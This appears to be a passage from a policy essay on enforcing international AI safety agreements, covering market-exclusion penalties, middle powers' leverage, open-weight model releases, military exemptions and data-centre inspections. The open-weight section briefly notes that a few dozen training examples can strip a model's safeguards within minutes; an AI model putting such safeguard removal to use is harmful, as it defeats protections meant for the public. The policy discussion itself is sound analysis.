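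The penalty could be far larger than any fine in current law. A developer that earns €20 billion a year, 30% of it in those countries, would lose €6 billion if excluded for a year, ten times the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size. If skipping a test saved the developer €50 million, a 1% chance of being caught and excluded for a year would outweigh the saving, because the expected loss would be €60 million.

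In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht calls the pursuit of leverage over AI development unrealistic and would rather see middle powers work on using AI well. They depend on the companies they would be threatening. If OpenAI and Anthropic left India, Indian businesses would lose their best tools while competitors elsewhere kept them. Each country would be tempted to let the models back in while the others held out, which is the same dilemma the developers face. The United States could also respond to a market ban by cutting off chips, or by cutting off models, as in the June order that Brookings cites.

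The EU's experience suggests that the sceptics go too far. Several leading American developers signed its code of practice and still sell there, though the EU hasn't yet asked them for anything as burdensome as a long delay. Leicht himself accepts that developers can't feasibly build wholly separate products for such markets, so a test required in Brussels or Delhi could improve the model that Americans use. Market access is therefore a good way to enforce testing and audits of products, but not a good way to slow research on models that a company keeps for itself.

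### Open-weight models

Closing a market or cutting off chips may punish a developer that has published a dangerous model's weights, but it won't remove the copies. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. That takes too little computing for any compute threshold to cover.

An agreement would therefore have to apply its strictest test before a model's weights are published, and testers would have to examine the model with its safeguards removed. If the model exceeded a capability threshold in that state, the developer could still sell it as a hosted service but would have to keep the weights private. This would most hurt Chinese companies and the poorer countries that rely on their models. Gomes warns that restrictions without an alternative would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised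 use. Supervised access at a low price would reduce that pressure, though it would leave those countries dependent on a foreign supplier.

Some control would remain over large-scale use. The recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, and an attacker who wanted thousands of copies would need many more. Registered data centres could refuse to run a banned model if they could recognise it. This would not stop someone with 64 unregistered chips, or anyone running a smaller model on an ordinary computer.

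### Military projects

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from AI rules. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. If a treaty copied that exemption, a government could continue a forbidden training run by taking it over and calling it a defence project. But neither the United States nor China would sign a treaty without the exemption, because they would have to show each other some of their most secret work.

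As in arms control, governments could compromise by counting chips without revealing what the chips compute. Each government could declare its military clusters and the number of chips in them, and let the other side check the total against the register and the power supply. This would limit the size of a military project but not its purpose, so promises about human control of weapons would remain almost impossible to verify. An AI agreement could also bar each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification, as American and Soviet treaties did from the 1970s onwards.

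A secret project is harder to deal with, because a state can hide a site underground, generate its own electricity and choose staff who won't talk. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the host can't refuse. No member has ever used that right. A similar right for data centres would be worth having, but a government would need good intelligence to know where to send the inspectors, and it would have to be willing to accuse a rival in public.
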